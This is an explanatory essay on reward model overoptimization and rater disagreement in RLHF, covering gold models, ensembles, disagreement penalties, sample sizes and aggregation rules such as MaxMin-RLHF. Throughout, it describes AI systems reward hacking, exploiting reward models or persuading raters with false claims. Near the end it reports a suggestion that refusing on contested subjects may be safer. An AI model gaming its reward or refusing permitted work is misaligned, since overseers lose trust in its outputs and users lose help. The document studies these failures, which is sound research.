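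The law fitted the data fairly well. Without noise, the curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gains, the range given in the paper's abstract. With noise, it explained 94.7% to 96.3%, and a curve based on ln *M* instead of its square root fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy, although the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers didn't report noisy results for the largest proxy.

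Noise in a third of the labels is a lot, but it doesn't represent a third of raters having different values, because the simulation uses the same gold reward to set the odds of each choice in every pair. In a real population, raters such as Anna and Dora may choose according to different values.

The final check also treats every reversed label as a mistake. Aouad and colleagues scored the optimized answers with the original, noise-free gold reward, as though all raters would agree if they made no mistakes. Their experiment shows that the law can hold despite many random errors, but it can't show what happens when some raters sincerely disagree, because it has only one set of values for judging answers. They leave testing the law with human preferences to future work.

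### Gold models and human ratings

Another recent gold model learned from votes on Reddit, as the models in Scruples did. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on pairs of human-written stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. On new pairs, the model agreed with the votes 79% of the time. The researchers then used it to label data for smaller reward models, and used those reward models to train language models to write stories.

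In one run, the gold model's Elo rating of the system, which is based on wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons, rose to 803 and then fell to 501. In the same study, reward models that reasoned before choosing a story predicted the gold model's choices better than ones that answered immediately. But in seven of eight comparisons, the ones that answered immediately produced systems with higher peak ratings. Accuracy on a fixed set of stories was therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model would work in training.

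The gold model could have the same problem. Its 79% agreement with people was for stories written by people, and Raychev and colleagues say this doesn't establish how well it agrees with people about stories that systems write after optimization. A follow-up with a different model as the judge was inconclusive. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) likewise used a learned gold model to approximate human preferences when it tested best-of-*n* with up to 405 drafts.

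Some researchers have asked people to judge the optimized results. Rafailov and colleagues cite *AlpacaFarm*, by Dubois and colleagues, as a study of overoptimization with users. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of reward hacking in image generators, also included a human comparison, in which a single rater, one of the paper's authors, judged the results for 30 prompts. Such a check might reveal an obvious defect that automatic scores missed, but with only one rater, it can't show whether other people would disagree.

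### What one panel's gold model can show about another

Suppose developers fit a gold model to one panel's judgments and get a best-of-*n* curve with the coefficients from the earlier example, *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2. They stop optimizing at the peak, *d* = 2.5. A second panel's judgments match the reward model's rankings less often, so the gold reward fitted to that panel rises more slowly at first, with *α* = 0.4 and the same *β*.

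| *d* | First panel's gold reward | Second panel's gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1.75 | 1.14 | 0.09 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

The second panel's reward peaks at *d* = 1 and returns to zero at *d* = 2. When the first panel's reward is highest, the second panel would be better off with the original system. Evaluating with the first gold model can't detect this, however accurately the model predicts the first panel's judgments, because its data doesn't include the second panel's.

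A gold model fitted to one panel can still show which of several proxies can be optimized furthest before the gold reward falls, and whether more data delays the fall. These results depend on how well the gold model predicts the panel's ratings of optimized answers, so developers need new ratings from the panel to check those predictions. Some failures will probably matter to other panels too. For example, if the gold reward falls because the system has started repeating rare words, a second panel is unlikely to approve, and a small sample of its ratings could confirm this.

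When people disagree about the right answer, results measured with one panel may not apply to another at all. If the system starts telling people that they owe their relatives nothing, the first panel's gold reward may rise while the second's falls. Even the score from a gold model fitted to both panels' pooled judgments can keep rising as optimization removes an answer that a minority prefers.

Developers could instead fit a separate gold model to each panel and average the two rewards. If a point of reward means the same to both panels and each has equal weight, the combined reward in the example peaks at *d* = 1.75. More weight on the first panel moves the peak towards 2.5, and more weight on the second moves it towards 1. The value of *d* at which overoptimization begins therefore depends on the panels' weights, which developers cannot determine by measuring the system's answers.

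## How can overoptimization be told apart from legitimate pluralism?

Developers can often distinguish overoptimization from legitimate pluralism by showing optimized answers to people and comparing their approval with the reward model's prediction. If approval falls in every group of raters, the developers have optimized too far, whichever group they care about most. If it rises in some groups and falls in others, whether they have optimized too far depends on how much weight they give each group. Developers can also check whether the reward model's uncertainty shrinks with more data, which helps distinguish a lack of knowledge about people's views from disagreement among them. These tests don't require a single correct label for each answer, but developers must name the panel whose approval they are measuring.

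### Predicted and measured approval

Suppose developers optimize an assistant against a reward model to several strengths. They recruit new raters from a defined panel to compare the optimized assistant's answers with fixed reference answers. The share of raters who prefer the optimized answer is its measured approval. The reward model's scores also predict this share. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that scores 2.2 points above the reference should be preferred by 90% of raters, and one that scores 0.2 points above it by 55%.

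If the reward model predicts 90% approval but only 55% of raters approve, optimization has probably found answers that the model overrates. If it had predicted 55%, the prediction would be accurate and the raters would simply disagree, so improving the model's accuracy wouldn't make the other 45% approve.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, ran this comparison with a single panel. They trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, optimized them to different strengths against an early version of their reward model, and asked raters to compare the models' summaries with ones written by people. Light optimization raised approval, but with stronger optimization approval fell short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually it declined as the reward model's scores rose.

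Accuracy on existing answers is a poor substitute for these new ratings. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the system trained on it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps explain why with an example in which an assistant gives each of two reasonable answers 49% of the time and a bad answer 2% of the time. Its reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature.

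Suppose 90% of people approve of one reasonable answer, 70% approve of the other, and 30% approve of the bad one, and only the bad answer has the irrelevant feature. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.42 and 0.58, so optimization favors the bad answer.

| Weight of the KL penalty | Average reward | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.48 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 0.57 | 49% |

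Among the original assistant's answers, those with higher reward tend to get higher approval, because the bad answer is too rare to affect the overall pattern. Light optimization mostly shifts the assistant towards the better of the two reasonable answers, but strong optimization makes it give the bad answer 69% of the time. Developers who tested only the original assistant, or only the lightly optimized one, would have missed this problem.

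### Other reasons for a gap

A reward model can be overconfident before any optimization, for example if developers trained it only on majority labels. Gao and colleagues corrected a similar problem in their simulation by rescaling the proxy scores to fit soft labels. Developers can do the same with human ratings of the original assistant's answers. If the model still predicts 75% approval where 60% of raters approve, they should check whether that 15-point gap grows with optimization.

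The new raters may also differ from the people whose judgments trained the model, in which case the gap reflects a difference between panels. *Hidden Consensus* cites research in which the demographic mix of raters, the treatment of disagreement and the rating scale all affected what a model learned. Developers should therefore recruit raters for at least part of the test in the same way as for the training data, and give them the same instructions and rating scale.

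A gap between predicted and measured approval doesn't always mean that optimization has gone too far. If the reward model's errors are only random noise, predicted approval might rise from 60% to 90% while measured approval rises from 60% to 70%. The prediction is too high, but people still prefer the new answers to the earlier ones.

A match between average predicted and actual approval can also be misleading. A model that predicts 55% approval for every question will match the overall average if actual approval is 90% on half of the questions and 20% on the other half. Comparing predictions with ratings separately for each kind of question would reveal the error. Even a match on every question wouldn't show that the dissent reflects real disagreement, since a model can also learn to predict how often raters make mistakes.

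To interpret a drop in a reward model's accuracy, developers also need to know how often raters agree with one another. In the summarization study, the larger reward model agreed with individual raters on 69.7% of pairs of summaries from a system trained without human feedback, but on only 62.3% of pairs from the optimized system. Agreement between two raters also fell, from 70.8% to about 60%, so the drop in accuracy may mean only that people found the optimized summaries harder to compare. Developers need the full comparison between predicted and measured approval to tell whether the system was exploiting the reward model.

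When a gap does reflect an error, small edits can help find it. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve existing summaries with minimal changes, then checked whether other people and the reward model preferred the edited versions. When an improvement made the summary longer, the larger reward model preferred it 89% of the time, the same rate as people. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only about 65% of the time, compared with 76% for people. The model therefore rewarded length too much, even by the standards of people who often preferred longer summaries themselves.

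### Which groups gain and which lose

The summarization study pooled its raters into one approval curve. With a panel like the one in DICES, where the raters' groups are known, developers could draw a separate curve for each group. The following test combines these two published methods, using invented numbers.

An assistant answers questions about family and money. One group of raters thinks nobody owes a relative a second loan, and the other thinks the duty to help remains. Both groups' scores start at zero, and developers measure them again at three increasing levels of optimization.

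| Step | First group | Second group | Average with equal weights | Average with 80/20 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no optimization) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.55 | −0.34 |

At step 2, the assistant is clearer and more considerate, which both groups like. At step 3, it starts insisting that nobody owes relatives anything. The first group's score rises by 0.2 and the second group's falls by 0.7. At step 4, the answers are long, repetitive and full of praise, and both groups prefer the original assistant.

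With equal weights, the average peaks at step 2, so step 3 counts as overoptimization. The peak moves to step 3 when the first group has more than 7/9 of the weight (about 78%), for example at 80%.

Step 4 is a failure under any weights. If *w* is the first group's weight, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the two groups' scores, the change in the average is

*w*Δ₁ + (1 − *w*)Δ₂.

When both changes are negative, the result is negative for every *w* from 0 to 1, and the same holds for any number of groups. This is true even if a point means different things to the two groups, because doubling every score in the second group would change the size of its loss but wouldn't turn it into a gain. At step 3, doubling those scores could change the verdict, so developers would need to decide how to compare the groups' scores as well as how to weight them.

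Developers can learn more about step 3 if they have predictions for each group, for example from a jury learning model. A prediction of −0.4 for the second group would mean the model predicted the loss correctly, and the loss was allowed by how the developers weighted the groups. A prediction of +0.5 would mean the model was wrong about this group. Perhaps the answers included a false claim about the law that only the second group noticed. Developers can correct that error without deciding how much the group's approval should count, then measure again to see how much of the loss remains.

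### Does more data reduce the uncertainty?

Suppose 15 of 25 raters prefer answer A to answer B. The best estimate is that 60% of the population prefers A, but the 95% confidence interval is about 41% to 79%, so the majority might prefer B. If 1,500 of 2,500 raters prefer A, the interval is about 58% to 62%. The extra ratings remove most of the uncertainty about the population, but about 40% of people still prefer B.

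Siththaranjan and colleagues draw the same distinction for distributional preference learning. The range of scores their method predicts reflects hidden context, so it can remain wide even with unlimited data. Developers can estimate the uncertainty that comes from limited data by using an *ensemble*, a set of reward models trained separately for the same task. If the models give an answer very different scores, the data are probably insufficient to determine how people would judge it.

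These parts suggest a test for a suspicious answer. Developers could collect new ratings of it and of similar answers, retrain the ensemble on increasing amounts of this data, and track its predictions. If the models converge on low approval, the original high score was an error. If they converge on a 60–40 split, people are divided. The new ratings have to cover optimized answers, because more ratings of ordinary ones may do little to improve predictions for the unusual text that optimization produces.

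Frequent mistakes by raters could also produce a split that more data wouldn't remove, so the remaining split isn't necessarily legitimate pluralism. Repeated ratings or written reasons would help distinguish mistakes from pluralism.

### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

Ensembles can also protect against exploitation, because an answer that scores well due to a quirk in one reward model may score badly with the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this defence in a simulation with a gold model. Developers can optimize the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

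None of these options removes errors that all the models share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reports that an earlier study by Eisenstein and colleagues found some failures that every member of an ensemble missed. Ensembles worked better when their members already differed before preference training.

Afrin and Shihab calculate how much an ensemble's shared errors reduce its value. If *J* models have errors of the same typical size, with an average correlation of *ρ*, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent models:

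*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*).

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 in this formula. At that correlation, a thousand models would be worth fewer than two. The 1.5 figure may be too low, however, because they measured the errors against another learned judge, and any random error in that judge's scores appears as an error shared by all four models.

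Disagreement within an ensemble can therefore be a misleading warning sign. In the following example, each model's error is the sum of a shared part and a separate part, and the ensemble has four models:

| Variance of the shared error | Variance of each separate error | Expected disagreement | Variance of the average's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 1.025 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

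The ensemble in the second row disagrees ten times as much, but the variance of its average's error is only about a quarter as large. Its members' mistakes partly cancel out, while the first ensemble's members agree on a shared mistake that averaging doesn't remove. Choosing the highest-scoring of many drafts makes the error worse, because it favours drafts whose average score is much too high. Afrin and Shihab show that if the average has no constant bias and its errors are no more extreme than a normal distribution allows, the expected overstatement for the best of *K* drafts is at most √(2*v* ln *K*), where *v* is the variance in the last column. For 32 drafts, the limit is about 2.7 for the first ensemble and 1.3 for the second.

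Afrin and Shihab report that Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Choosing answers for new ratings by how much the ensemble's models disagreed worked no better than choosing at random.

Afrin and Shihab then prove that no analysis of the models' scores alone can reveal an error that all the models share. If three reward models score an answer 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, its true quality could be 0.9, with errors of −0.1, 0 and 0.1. It could also be 0.2, with errors of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The scores and the disagreement between them are the same in both cases, so developers need evidence from outside the ensemble, such as new human ratings.

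The same arithmetic applies when two panels disagree. If one panel values the answer at 0.9 and another at 0.2, the ensemble's score is about right for the first panel and far too high for the second. These scores can't show which panel's rating is the "true quality". Afrin and Shihab's proof assumes that there is a target quality, and developers who apply it to a moral question have to choose that target.

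The benefits of ensembles are easier to measure on questions with known answers. Afrin and Shihab used 320 mathematics problems, with up to 32 drafts per problem from a small language model that rarely solved them. On the 120 test problems, choosing the draft with the highest average score from five reward models gave a correct answer 10% of the time, compared with about 37% for a perfect judge. The ensemble's success rate was 2.8 percentage points higher than the average for its members used alone, and it overstated the quality of its chosen drafts by less. More complicated ways of combining the scores were not clearly better at finding correct drafts than a plain average.

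### Penalizing answers that divide raters

Some researchers want to use disagreement between raters as a warning of reward hacking. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes reducing an action's score when either an ensemble or the human raters disagree about it. The adjusted score is

*μ* / (1 + *λ*(*ασ*ₘ + *βσ*ₕ)),

where *μ* is the average estimate of the action's value, *σ*ₘ is the standard deviation across the ensemble, and *σ*ₕ is the standard deviation across raters. The experiments set *λ* to 2 and both *α* and *β* to 0.5, so the score becomes *μ* / (1 + *σ*ₘ + *σ*ₕ).

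In the main experiment, a program moved around a grid with a goal worth 10 points and three traps worth 4 points each, although visiting the traps went against the true objective. With a standard learning method, the program visited traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 rounds of training. With the discount, visits fell 93.6%, to 274.

The three "human" raters in this experiment were simulated. All three gave noisy estimates of the reward, and one was programmed to be five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere, so high disagreement marked the traps by design. The experiment shows that the method can use such a signal when it exists, but not that disagreement between real people signals a trap. Singha acknowledges that real feedback also reflects biases, fatigue and changing preferences, and calls for tests with people.

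The method assumes that the likely error in the reward grows with disagreement. That is reasonable when raters disagree because they are confused, but when their values differ, the average reward may describe the panel accurately and the method will still discount it.

The case of the man who refused his sister a loan shows how the formula affects a contested answer. Five people give each of two answers a score out of ten, and the ensemble's uncertainty is zero for both.

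| Answer | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your refusal was reasonable" | 9, 9, 9, 5, 5 | 7.4 | 2.19 | 2.32 |
| "Family matters can be difficult" | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.00 |

All five people rate the definite answer higher, including the two who have doubts about it, but the formula ranks the vague one above it. The method can therefore penalize a contested answer even when everyone finds it more acceptable than the alternative.

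The result also depends on the rating scale. If the same ratings are divided by ten to fit a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted scores are 0.61 and 0.40, so the definite answer scores higher. Developers can offset this by changing *λ*, but then they are choosing how heavily to penalize dissent, and they can't determine the right amount from the ratings.

A safer version might discount only the ensemble's disagreement, which more data can reduce. In another of Singha's comparisons, the standard method hit traps 16.2 times on average. Discounting only the raters' disagreement reduced this to 9, discounting only the ensemble's disagreement reduced it to 4, and discounting both brought it close to zero. The ensemble's disagreement was the more useful signal even though the experiment was designed so that the raters' disagreement would point to the traps. However, the ensemble's disagreement would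 not reveal errors that all its members share.

The discount also does not correct for errors that raters share. If all five raters believed the same false claim about the law, their ratings would agree and the formula would apply no penalty. Singha similarly warns that the method would preserve discriminatory preferences if raters expressed them consistently.

### How many ratings these tests need

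Small changes in approval are expensive to detect. Suppose approval in one group falls from 70% to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, developers need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

independent ratings at each strength of optimization. With four strengths and two groups, that comes to about 11,000 ratings. With only 100 ratings per strength in each group, developers would miss the fall about 88% of the time. "No significant loss" in a small group can therefore simply mean that the test was too weak.

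Detecting large failures takes far fewer ratings. About 90 per strength are enough to detect a fall from 70% to 50%, so a modest panel could catch an assistant that has started to produce nonsense. Disagreements over values may be harder to detect, especially when the objecting group is small.

The calculation assumes that ratings are independent, but one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. If each rater judges 14 answers and the correlation between one person's ratings is 0.1, developers need 1 + 13 × 0.1 = 2.3 times as many ratings, or about 3,150 per strength in each group. The same formula describes an ensemble's shared errors, because correlated errors, like correlated ratings, repeat some of the same information. Having the same people judge answers at every strength can recover some of the lost precision, because a rater's strictness then affects every strength alike.

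Testing many groups creates the opposite problem. If approval hasn't changed in any of 20 groups, and developers test each one separately at the 5% level, there is about a 64% chance that at least one group will appear to have changed. They can correct for this with a stricter threshold, but then they need even more ratings.

### Choosing groups to hide a loss

The choice of groups can also hide a loss that is visible in the individual ratings. Suppose 60 of 100 raters raise their score for an assistant by one point and 40 lower it by one point. If developers divide the raters into two age groups, each with 30 who raised their score and 20 who lowered it, both groups' averages rise by 0.2. If developers instead divide them by their views on family duty, one group's average may rise by a full point while the other's falls by the same amount. A company could truthfully report that approval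 rose in every age group even though 40 people thought the assistant had become worse.

This trick can't hide a drop in every rater's score, however the groups are chosen. If the groups include everyone and the average across all raters falls, at least one group's average must fall too.

Developers can also group raters in a way that excuses a real failure. After an assistant becomes repetitive, a few raters may give it higher scores by accident or carelessness. If developers put those raters in a separate group, one group will appear to have gained and the other to have lost, and the repetition will look like a matter of taste. Sorting raters by their answers would produce this pattern even if the ratings were random.

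To avoid mistaking chance differences between groups for real ones, developers should choose the groups before they see the results. If they want groups based on how people rate, as in Sorensen and colleagues' work on DICES, they can form them from ratings of one set of questions and measure approval on another. Only a stable difference in outlook should then appear in the second set. Developers can also check for chance differences by shuffling the group labels among raters, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did.

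### When new ratings are wrong too

Optimization can also find answers that persuade people without being good. If a false but convincing answer has 90% predicted approval and 90% of raters approve, comparing the two figures won't reveal a problem. Approval might rise in every group as well, and an ensemble trained on these ratings would become more confident with more data.

Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarization project in which raters thought the summaries were good but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. They attribute this to a mismatch between the quality the researchers wanted and what the raters judged. In their own project, they gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how well they were doing. Raters then agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, while researchers agreed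 with each other on 73%.

Better instructions and feedback therefore seem able to bring raters' judgments close to the researchers'. That makes sense for summaries, where the researchers had defined the task and could check whether a summary matched the post. In the loan case, the same training could teach Dora to give the researchers' answer even if she still disagreed with it. Agreement would rise, but the test would no longer measure what the panel thinks.

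The effect of summary length shows how hard it can be to tell whether raters have been misled. The optimized summaries were longer than those written by people, and adjusting for length reduced their approval by about five percentage points, to roughly 65% for the larger model. Length itself may have impressed raters, or they may have valued the extra detail. Stiennon and colleagues note that the right length depends on how one balances brevity against coverage, so part of the effect could be a legitimate preference.

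Developers could look for misled raters by varying what people see before they judge. Suppose an assistant tells the man that he was right to refuse because the law treats a second loan to a relative as a gift, and suppose this legal claim is false. Developers randomly divide raters into four groups. One judges the answer as usual, one gets more time, one receives the correct legal information, and one reads a critique of the answer.

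If 80% of raters without the legal information approve but only 50% of those with it do, about 30 percentage points of the approval depended on the false claim. The remaining split may reflect different views of family duty. Extra time will help only if raters can discover the error themselves, for example by rereading the question or looking up the law. Stiennon and colleagues suggest training systems to help people evaluate difficult answers, but leave this to future work.

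A skilful critic could also mislead people by lowering their approval of a sound answer as much as their approval of a false one. Developers should therefore test critiques on answers whose factual claims they have already checked. If approval of accurate answers falls as far as approval of false ones, the critique is changing people's minds without helping them find errors.

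## Whose judgment should define the reward when disagreement remains?

Developers have to decide whose judgments count and how to combine them, because even complete knowledge of everyone's views doesn't determine the best answer. In the loan case with three answers, A is that the man's refusal is reasonable, B is that he should help his sister in some other way, and C is that he should lend her the money. As before, 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Assume that these views are stable and that repeated questioning has ruled out slips.

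Some rules also depend on how strongly people feel, which rankings don't show. For those rules, the table uses assumed scores of two points for each rater's first choice, one for their second and none for their last. The final column describes what would count as overoptimization while the reward model's score keeps rising.

| Rule | Selection | Further information needed | Overoptimization |
|---|---|---|---|
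| Majority vote | A | Who votes | New answers lose a vote against earlier ones |
| Average approval | B | Strength of feeling on a common scale | The average score falls |
| Worst-off group's approval | A a third of the time, B two thirds | Groups, and scores that are comparable between them | The lowest group score falls |
| Chosen jury | A or B, depending on the seats | Jurors and a voting rule | The jury's rating falls |
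| Written policy | Whatever the policy favours | The policy and experts to apply it | Experts find more violations |
| Set of acceptable answers | A and B, if raters accept their top two and a majority is enough | Separate judgments of acceptability, and a threshold | More answers fall outside the set |
| Several reward functions | A 60% of the time, B 40% | The split among raters on each pair | Answers get worse by the standard of the function behind them, or the mix drifts from the split |

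If optimization moves the assistant from always giving B to always giving A, the change is an improvement under majority voting, because 60% of raters prefer A. It is overoptimization under average approval, because the average score falls from 1.4 to 1.2, and under the worst-off-group rule, because that group's score falls from 1 to 0.

Majority voting can also fail to produce a winner. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then each answer loses to one of the others by two to one. An assistant could switch from A to C, then to B, and back to A, and a majority of raters would prefer each new answer to the one before it.

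Average approval avoids such cycles but depends on how large the scores are. If A's supporters gave it ten points instead of two, its average would rise to 6 and it would easily beat B. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defines this target as a sum of individual users' utilities, so developers need to measure, on a common scale, how much each answer matters to each person. Developers who pool labels are also applying a rule for combining judgments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if those labels come from unrepresentative contractors, the result doesn't reflect society's preferences.

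On a jury of twelve, A wins a majority vote if its supporters hold seven seats. If the jury averages its members' points instead, A needs nine supporters to win outright.

If a written policy defines the reward, the raters' percentages no longer matter. "Support lawful choices that adults make about their own money" favours A, while "Offer practical help without judging the family" favours B. People can read and criticize such a policy before anyone applies it. But *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) warns that principles fixed in advance can impose a narrow set of values, and discusses Constitutional AI, a training method based on written principles, as an example. Experts may apply a policy consistently, as DICES's safety experts were meant to, but their consistency doesn't justify what the policy requires.

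A set of acceptable answers suits questions with more than one good reply. *Hidden Consensus* gives the example of Malaysia's independence date. "1957" refers to the independence of the Federation of Malaya, and "1963" to the formation of Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Both can be valid, regardless of which is more popular. The study defines a valid answer as one acceptable from a legitimate cultural, historical or moral point of view, so someone still has to decide which points of view are legitimate. Developers who instead use a vote must choose a threshold. In the loan case, a two-thirds threshold leaves only B, while a 40% threshold admits all three answers.

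### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train an assistant for whichever group it currently serves worst. If *r*ᵤ is group *u*'s reward, the method looks for the system that maximizes

minᵤ E[*r*ᵤ] − *β* × KL distance.

One method first sorts raters into groups by their choices. It assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During reinforcement learning, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the assistant to raise that group's average.

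Suppose the assistant in the loan case gives A a share *q* of the time and B the rest of the time. A's supporters then average 1 + *q* points and B's supporters average 2 − 2*q*. Ignoring the KL penalty, the lower average is highest when the two are equal, at *q* = 1/3. The group sizes don't affect this result, so it would be the same if the split were 99 to 1.

The scale of the scores affects how often the assistant gives each answer. If B's supporters doubled all their scores, the assistant would give A 60% of the time. They would get their favourite answer less often because the method would treat them as better off.

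Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a single reward model must misrepresent a sufficiently distinctive group. The gap between the pooled model's parameters and those that fit the group is at least

*ε*(1 − *η*) / (4*D*),

where *η* is the group's share of the population, *ε* measures how distinctive its preferences are, and *D* is a limit on the size of the numbers that represent an answer. With the other terms fixed, reducing a group's share from 50% to 10% makes this minimum gap 1.8 times as large.

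They tested this with raters simulated by GPT-4. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 71.6% and 42%, so the model did worse than random guessing on the minority's choices.

The researchers then compared each trained assistant with the original model on 50 questions. On one dataset, the MaxMin assistant won 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. An assistant trained on the ten-to-one data won 55.1% and 45.1%. But the MaxMin reward models appear to have learned from equal groups, so a fairer comparison is with an assistant whose single reward model was trained on balanced data, which won 56% and 52%.

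MaxMin-RLHF has trouble with small minorities, and minorities are often small. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated one of the original MaxMin-RLHF experiments, in which most raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The minority had to make up about 20% of the data before MaxMin-RLHF served both groups about equally. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's ratings, so a small group's model is inaccurate. SharedRep-RLHF instead learns common traits from everyone's ratings and estimates separately how much each group values them, which improved win rates by up to 20%. *MPO* (2025) adds that training and balancing several reward models takes a lot of computation and can be unstable.

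Careless raters can cause a different failure. Suppose a third group clicks at random, and its reward model gives every answer half a point. If the original assistant gives A, B and C equally often, it scores one point with each sincere group and half a point with the random one. Nothing can raise that lowest score, so the KL penalty keeps the assistant unchanged. It still gives C a third of the time, although every sincere rater prefers B to C. Developers therefore need to check rating quality before giving any group this much influence.

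### Several reward functions that match the split

Halpern and colleagues replace the single reward model with a small collection of reward functions, each with a weight. They call the collection *pairwise calibrated* if, for any two answers, the total weight of the functions that prefer one answer matches the share of people who prefer it. If *p** is that share and *p̂* is the total weight, the collection is *ε*-pairwise calibrated when

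E[(*p̂* − *p**)²] ≤ *ε*,

averaged over questions and over pairs of answers from the original system.

A mixture of two functions matches the loan case exactly. One ranks the answers A, B, C and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 0.4. No other mixture of rankings works. Everyone prefers B to C, so the 60% who prefer A to B must also prefer A to C. Since only 60% prefer A to C, nobody is left to rank the answers B, A, C. Other cases are less clear, because different populations can produce the same split on every pair.

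The main theorem shows that the collection can be small however large the population is, with the number of functions needed for an error of *ε* growing in proportion to 1/*ε*. An opinion poll works for the same reason. If developers could draw *k* people at random and copy their preferences exactly, the expected squared error on a pair would be *p**(1 − *p**)/*k*, which is at most 1/(4*k*). With twenty-five people, the expected squared error would be at most 0.01, or typical errors of up to ten percentage points.

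The theorem guarantees that such a collection exists, but not that developers can find it. Halpern and colleagues also prove that no efficient method can always find a perfectly calibrated collection, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. This result holds even for a single question when the split on every pair is known.

They therefore use an approximate method that adds one reward model at a time. The first is trained on the raters' split instead of the majority's choice. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and this model ranks A higher, the collection gives A 100% of the weight instead of 60%. The next model is trained on that error, which pushes it towards B. The program then adjusts all the weights and repeats, concentrating on the pairs with the largest errors.

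The researchers built collections of up to eight models from an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They used human judgments from MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries, and other models' scores from PersonalLLM. On new questions, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible result for a single reward function that always picks the majority's answer. Improvements tapered off at around six models.

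A function that always picks the majority answer is an easy baseline to beat. If raters split 60–40 in favor of A, its squared error is 0.16, while a Bradley–Terry model that correctly predicts a 60% chance of choosing A has no error on that pair. The experiments therefore don't show that several functions predict the split better than one model with accurate probabilities. Separate functions are useful because each can train an assistant with a consistent point of view. Developers can then show users several answers, let them choose an assistant, or pick an assistant at random according to the functions' weights.

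To check whether the functions differed, Halpern and colleagues used each one to rank 100 drafts for each of 50 questions. The rankings differed, though least for the Reddit summaries. Some of the differences may come from the models' errors rather than people's values. The researchers also didn't optimize assistants against the functions, so the experiments don't show whether the functions would still match the split on optimized answers.

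Halpern and colleagues suggest that on highly contested subjects, a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than matching the population, though they warn that apparently neutral answers can contain hidden bias.

### How the choice of raters and rules changes a model

Ali and colleagues tested some of these choices with human ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot replies about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The replies came from a model without safety filters. The researchers then trained seven language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the ratings and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

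Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on average. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and using White raters' ratings instead of Black raters' raised it by 0.046. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings, so these differences don't come from the amount of data. Raters within each group also disagreed with one another, with agreement (alpha) between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity.

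The treatment of disagreement had a larger effect:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that preserving it makes models safer. The comparison with majority voting supports this, but averaging worked almost as well as preserving disagreement, even though it also reduces each reply's ratings to one number. The amount of data may explain part of these results. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the 1,761 replies, so requiring full agreement would leave only about 260 replies, compared with 5,475 individual ratings.

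"Safer" here also means less toxic according to GPT-4o-mini. Its scores matched human experts' judgments 85% of the time, but the men and women in the study disagreed about toxicity.

### Which disagreements should count?

One side of this debate fears that majorities will override the people a decision affects most. In the DICES conversation about a lynching tree, for example, most Black raters considered the reply unsafe, but a mostly White panel would probably have called it safe. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that the unfairness begins when developers define the training objective, so corrections after deployment don't address the cause. Its evidence comes from controlled preference data, and it leaves tests on real datasets to future work.

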